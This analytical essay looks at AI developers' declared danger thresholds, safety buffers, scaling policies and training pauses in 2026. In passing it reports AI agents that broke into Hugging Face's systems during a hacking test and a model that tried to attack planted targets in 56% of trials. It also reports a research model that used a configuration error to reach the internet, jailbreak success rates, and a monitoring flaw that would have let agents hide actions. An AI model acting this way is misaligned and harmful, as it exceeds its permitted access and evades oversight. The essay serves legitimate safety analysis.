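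Outsiders cannot fully check the result. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help others go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood against the threshold.

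### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic has declared two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make, obtain and use known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons. According to an outside review by MCNAIR, Anthropic already treats several models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as having reached CB-1. Anthropic has concluded that they fall short of CB-2, a judgment that depends on whether they can stand in for expert researchers or substantially speed up their work.

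A model can be far past the first threshold without anyone knowing how near it is to the second, CB-2. Tests of established knowledge show whether a model could help a novice, but they reveal little about whether it could help an expert discover something new. The most direct evidence of CB-2 would be a new weapon, which no one can safely check.

MCNAIR found that Anthropic's newest automated test for CB-2 was from May 2026, before the release of Mythos 5.1. It recommends new tests developed with outside groups, more trials with human participants and independent risk assessments. Trials with people can measure how much a model helps someone in practice, but they take far longer than automated tests, so the model may have changed before the results are in.

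### Working out a safety buffer

A developer can allow for these errors by leaving a safety buffer between its stopping point and the estimated catastrophe threshold. An example with invented numbers shows how large the buffer might have to be. Suppose that catastrophe becomes possible at a 50% time horizon of 40 hours (nobody has established such a level), that the horizon doubles every four months, and that the developer tests its models every two months.

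METR's estimate for an early version of Mythos Preview was about 16 hours, with an upper bound of 55. The true horizon could therefore be about 3.4 times the estimate. Before the next test, it could grow by a further factor of √2, or 1.41. The developer can safely continue to the next test only if

estimate × 3.4 × 1.41 < 40 hours,

which means an estimate below about 8.2 hours. Once a test shows more than that, the developer has to stop. If the estimate was in fact correct, the model would have needed another nine months to reach 40 hours.

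About seven of the buffer's nine months cover measurement error, and the other two cover the gap between tests. Testing every month would let the developer continue to 9.8 hours and recover one month. A test whose upper bound was only twice its estimate would let it continue to 14 hours and recover three months. The next table repeats the calculation with the intervals METR has given for other models.

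| Interval taken from | Estimate and upper bound | Stop once a test shows more than | Progress given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 and 5.8 hours | 13 hours | 6 months |
| Mythos Preview | 16 and 55 hours | 8.2 hours | 9 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 and 40 hours | 8.0 hours | 9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 and 66 hours | 5.1 hours | 12 months |

Even these buffers may be too small. A 95% interval leaves about a one in 40 chance that the true figure is above the upper bound, which is a large risk if crossing means extinction. The interval also covers only random measurement error. If better tools could double the model's horizon after the test, the developer would have to stop at 4.1 hours, 13 months early. METR's tests take at least one to two weeks, and two weeks of development in the meantime would lower the limit from 8.2 hours to 7.5.

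Faster progress has a mixed effect. If the horizon doubled every two months instead of four, the developer would have to stop at a 5.8-hour horizon, but it would give up less than six months of progress.

The buffer puts a cautious developer at a disadvantage in a race. A rival that trusted its estimates completely, and allowed only for the two months between tests, would continue until a test showed 28 hours. That would put it seven months ahead of the cautious developer, but its model's true horizon could be as high as 97 hours. More precise tests would reduce the cautious developer's disadvantage, which would help even if they did nothing to make the technology safer.

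### Safeguards that fail in use

A model past a declared threshold may still be safe to use if its safeguards work, so developers have to test those too. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra at least once. OpenAI therefore adds separate systems that look for misuse and monitor risky accounts, so a request the model accepts may still fail.

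Tests before release can't show whether every layer of safeguards will keep working. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. According to the blog post on its risk report, Anthropic then revised its earlier assessment of the danger from known chemical and biological weapons because its safeguards had been weaker than it believed, not because its models had become more capable.

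### One threshold or many?

The race models place the catastrophe threshold at a single level of capability. The tests suggest there are at least three separate dangers, in hacking, weapons and automated AI research, and a model may be close to the threshold for one and far from the threshold for another. If three independent dangers each carried a 10% risk at the next step, the chance that at least one would occur would be about 27%. A developer that checked each danger separately against a 10% limit would approve the step without noticing the combined risk.

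A more capable model is not always more dangerous. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, and placed tempting targets around them to see whether models would break into those instead of doing the work. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests. Astra, which is better at hacking, never did. This was one simulated experiment, but it shows why a capability score cannot establish how dangerous a model is.

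The harm a model could do also depends on how much access a customer has. OpenAI measured Astra's hacking ability with access that ordinary users don't have. Timing matters too, because a flaw that could bring down thousands of systems today is harmless once their owners have fixed it. A model that finds flaws may therefore be most dangerous before defenders have had a chance to use it.

Anthropic has moved some way toward this view. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the documentation for Mythos Preview, says the company's 2026 policy puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi is glad that Anthropic considers both the total risk from its models and the risk they add to what other companies' models already create, but he finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among its main threats. An overall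 assessment can use more of the evidence, but it doesn't give rivals or regulators a clear threshold to check.

A single catastrophe threshold could still lie beyond all these smaller ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to defeat any safeguard people could build. If they are right, safeguards stop working past some level of capability, and tests for hacking or weapons skills would be little help in estimating how far away that level is.

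Below that level, the most advanced developer might not be the one that causes the disaster. A company with a weaker model and poor safeguards could cross a threshold that the leader had passed safely.

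## What developers did near their own declared thresholds

A careful leader has to decide how to respond to a careless rival. The main AI companies have written their answers into voluntary frameworks, which define thresholds and set out what each company will do when a model reaches one. The companies can rewrite these frameworks.

### What the rules require

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. If a model reaches the Critical level in any of these, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

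Google DeepMind (2025) sets "critical capability levels" and applies safeguards before a model reaches one. It also explicitly judges whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, was firmer. It committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026 with version 3.0. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

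A developer's own plans can be much less strict than what it recommends for the industry. For models that could help a well-funded team create new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to such weapons. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

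The thresholds also differ between companies. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling of the rate of progress. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman AI researcher or several months of producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of 1.9, which is close to Anthropic's threshold but, allowing for the different baselines, probably well short of OpenAI's. Two companies that each promised to stop at their own threshold could therefore stop at very different levels.

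### Clauses that depend on rivals

A clause in OpenAI's policy allows it to lower its safeguards in an area if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it first appeared.

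Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards block 80%. If the same tricks defeat both companies' safeguards, OpenAI could lower its block rate to 81% without adding to the danger, because anyone who got past its safeguards could already get past the rival's. If the safeguards fail independently, an attacker who tries each model once would succeed 35% of the time after that change, up from 21%, so OpenAI should keep its safeguards as they are.

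When the condition on overall risk is met, OpenAI's minimum safeguards depend on those of the least careful company with a comparable model. If that company's safeguards weakened to 60%, OpenAI's minimum would fall too. This resembles Polborn's model, in which the most reckless developer sets the level for everyone. But two companies that both follow OpenAI's rule cannot lower each other's minimum, since each must stay more protective than the other. Only a company without such a rule can start the decline. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it announced its decisions about Astra in August and September 2026.

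Anthropic's commitments work the other way, becoming stricter when its rivals are careful or far behind. It promises to delay development if necessary in two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It then needs a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It then has to match or exceed their protections.

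Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind. The delay in the first promise can last only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second promise is also hard to trigger, because it requires evidence that every relevant competitor is being careful. If there were four competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of proving itself careful, the chance that all four would do so would be 41%.

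Anthropic argues that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This reasoning resembles that in Tan's model, including the saviour premium. Yet Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

A conditional promise can support restraint in a stag hunt, but a developer that makes one gives up the chance to get a rival to stop earlier by stopping first. How much Anthropic lost by dropping its old pledge depends on whether rivals had believed it. Rivals had some reason to doubt it, since Anthropic could always amend the policy.

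### Limits that moved as models came closer

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective judgments than it would have liked. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, though its policy required one only for models past the threshold. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

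Anthropic has since clarified its threshold for AI research twice. In April it specified that the doubling referred to overall progress in AI capabilities, not to the productivity of researchers. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Each change ruled out a reading under which models would have reached the threshold sooner.

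Anthropic describes the April change as a clarification. It says it made the July change because the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been hard to define. Both explanations are plausible, and the company published the changes. But a company that wanted to avoid crossing its threshold might make the same revisions, so readers cannot determine the motive from the text alone.

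Anthropic also gave up an explicit safety buffer. Its original policy called for a sixfold margin in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in an illustration in Anthropic's policy, this margin equals about ten months of growth. That is close to the nine months in the earlier example based on METR's estimate for Mythos Preview.

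In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its fixed sixfold margin with a requirement to argue that its models were far enough from a threshold. It admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and it said the science was too immature to set a precise one. Anthropic dropped the number because of this uncertainty, which would normally be a reason for a larger buffer.

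### From the July attack to Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided which types of work could safely resume.

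OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. Astra had played no part in the attack, but after the August 7 warning about the model's cyber capabilities, OpenAI paused any Astra work that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

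The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research without giving a figure. OpenAI estimates that ongoing monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, so with a fixed budget it could do only about 83% as much of that work as before. This evidence fits the shared budget in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues better than Polborn's first model, in which developers give up nothing by showing restraint.

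When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1, it also announced that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. It planned to release the model widely but at first limit its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier, on August 28.

The duty to halt development at the Critical level therefore never completely stopped work on Astra. OpenAI tightened its controls before it was sure that the model had reached the threshold, as a cautious developer should. But it described the safeguards needed for a Critical model and judged Astra's sufficient in the same announcement, so outsiders could not tell whether it had set the standard in advance or adapted it to the model. OpenAI had also said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On August 18,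 after the first warning about Astra, it was still saying that it would make the update.

### Another pause and a model held back

In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. OpenAI fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found and resumed training on October 1.

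The evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A rival relying on OpenAI's announcement would have known that training had stopped and resumed, but not how much safer it had become.

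OpenAI then proposed a stricter rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Training would stop unless the developer could make a case for going on, whereas a test for a declared threshold lets training continue until someone finds a dangerous capability. OpenAI treats a full safety case, of the kind used in aviation, as a distant goal.

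By November 18, OpenAI was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites it as an example of a model that needed more time to meet its safety standards. The table lists the main stops of 2026, including one by Anthropic.

| What the company held back | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks |
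| OpenAI's largest planned training run | The attack and Astra's cyber capabilities | Until August 28 |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | A research model's access to the internet | Until October 1 |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More time needed to meet safety standards | Still held back on November 18 |
| Anthropic's training of its next model | Higher safety standards, with no incident | From November to at least January |

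OpenAI's training pauses resemble those in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a leader somewhat above the safety level waits for safety to catch up. OpenAI did not make the pauses conditional on any rival's behavior, and it ended them when it judged its safeguards adequate. The attack was also a warning shot of the kind Tan's argument does not rule out, because OpenAI learned from it that its systems were less secure than it had believed.

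There is little sign that OpenAI's pauses led other developers to stop. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic kept releasing new models in the months before its own delay, including updates to its most advanced ones.

### Pledges in September

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the industry to pace the frontier, so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies.

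The companies gave up little by supporting the idea, and the letter asked for tools rather than an immediate pause. The pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit embedded evaluators were more substantial, because they give outsiders access to information that companies normally keep secret. They are also the clearest case of one company matching another's restraint, although both companies pledged to be more open rather than to slow down.

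Anthropic and several other leading companies also signed the White House accord, an agreement with President Trump to police their own AI models. In the race models, each company needs to know what its rivals are doing, and self-policing does little to solve that problem. Two months after the accord, Amodei called for requirements that went further, including mandatory testing by government agencies or independent organizations.

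### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* as saying the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

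The six-week delay applies to the start of pre-training, though some headlines described it as a delay in releasing a model. Scripps News separately reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that developers can change the risk of disaster by how they build and test AI systems, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. That view fits a model with a rising safety level much better than one in which danger depends only on capability.

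Leading American companies are often only a few months apart, by Amodei's account, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If a rival were three months behind and kept the same pace, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of Anthropic's lead. Against a rival six to 12 months behind, it would use up an eighth to a quarter.

Investors did not seem to expect a serious loss. Anthropic had been listed on the stock market for less than two weeks, and HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that its shares rose 8% after the announcement, a gain of roughly $100 billion for a company valued at around $1.3 trillion. Investors may have thought that six weeks hardly mattered, that rivals would slow down too, or that better security was worth the delay. One day's price movement is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right,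 or whether unrelated news moved the shares. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was facing mounting criticism from AI safety advocates, who had once been its closest allies.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. This would add at most about 12% to a four-month cycle between model generations, but almost 50% if AI shortened the cycle to one month. The rule would slow development most when self-improvement was fastest, unless researchers could do other useful work in the meantime.

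This decision comes closer to pacing than any other in 2026, because Anthropic slowed down before an accident forced it to. It did so nine months after dropping its promise to pause. Like OpenAI's pauses, the delay was temporary. It was due to end in January, so any rival that wanted to slow down in response would have only until then.

### Restraint or ordinary competition

OpenAI went past its Critical threshold with stronger safeguards, as its framework allows. A company deliberately going as close to a danger as it dared would probably advance quickly toward a limit, slow down near it and stop just short. Because a company can pass a declared threshold of this kind with stronger safeguards, passing it is little evidence of how near the company thinks the catastrophe threshold is.

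Most of what the companies did has simpler explanations. They released better models because customers pay for them, and OpenAI's training pauses followed failures in its own systems. Some of the safety work also serves ordinary business interests. For example, Anthropic's new computing clusters make its models and research secrets harder to steal, and it would want to protect those even if AI posed no danger.

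The best evidence that rivalry affected a safety limit is Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pledge. The company wrote that it could not commit to the stricter measures alone because overall risk depends on what every developer does. This shows that competition changed a promise, but not that Anthropic trained or released any model that the old promise would have stopped.

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's written rules were stricter than Anthropic's because they still included a duty to halt. Yet both companies paused some work and continued the rest, and Anthropic's rules did not require its longest announced delay. The frameworks are therefore a poor guide to when a company will stop. Accidents, leaders' judgment and what the companies expected to lose by waiting seem to have mattered at least as much.

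### Limits set in law

Two laws set thresholds based on training compute, the total calculation used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers above these thresholds must, for example, assess risks and report serious incidents, but crossing a threshold does not require them to halt.

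A developer might stay just below a compute threshold if complying would cost more than the extra compute was worth. Many models just under the threshold and few just above it would suggest this, though smaller companies might also stop there because they had run out of money. The pattern would therefore be little evidence that developers feared a catastrophe.

A developer could also build more capable models while staying below a compute line. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a model trained with just under 10²⁵ operations could match one that would originally have needed nine times as many. The companies most likely to reach a catastrophe threshold first also have the least reason to stay below these lines, because they could lose their lead by doing so.

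In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that applies relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to the requirements of California's Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's duty to halt at the Critical level and Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead are therefore binding under these laws only to the extent that the companies have included them in their compliance documents.
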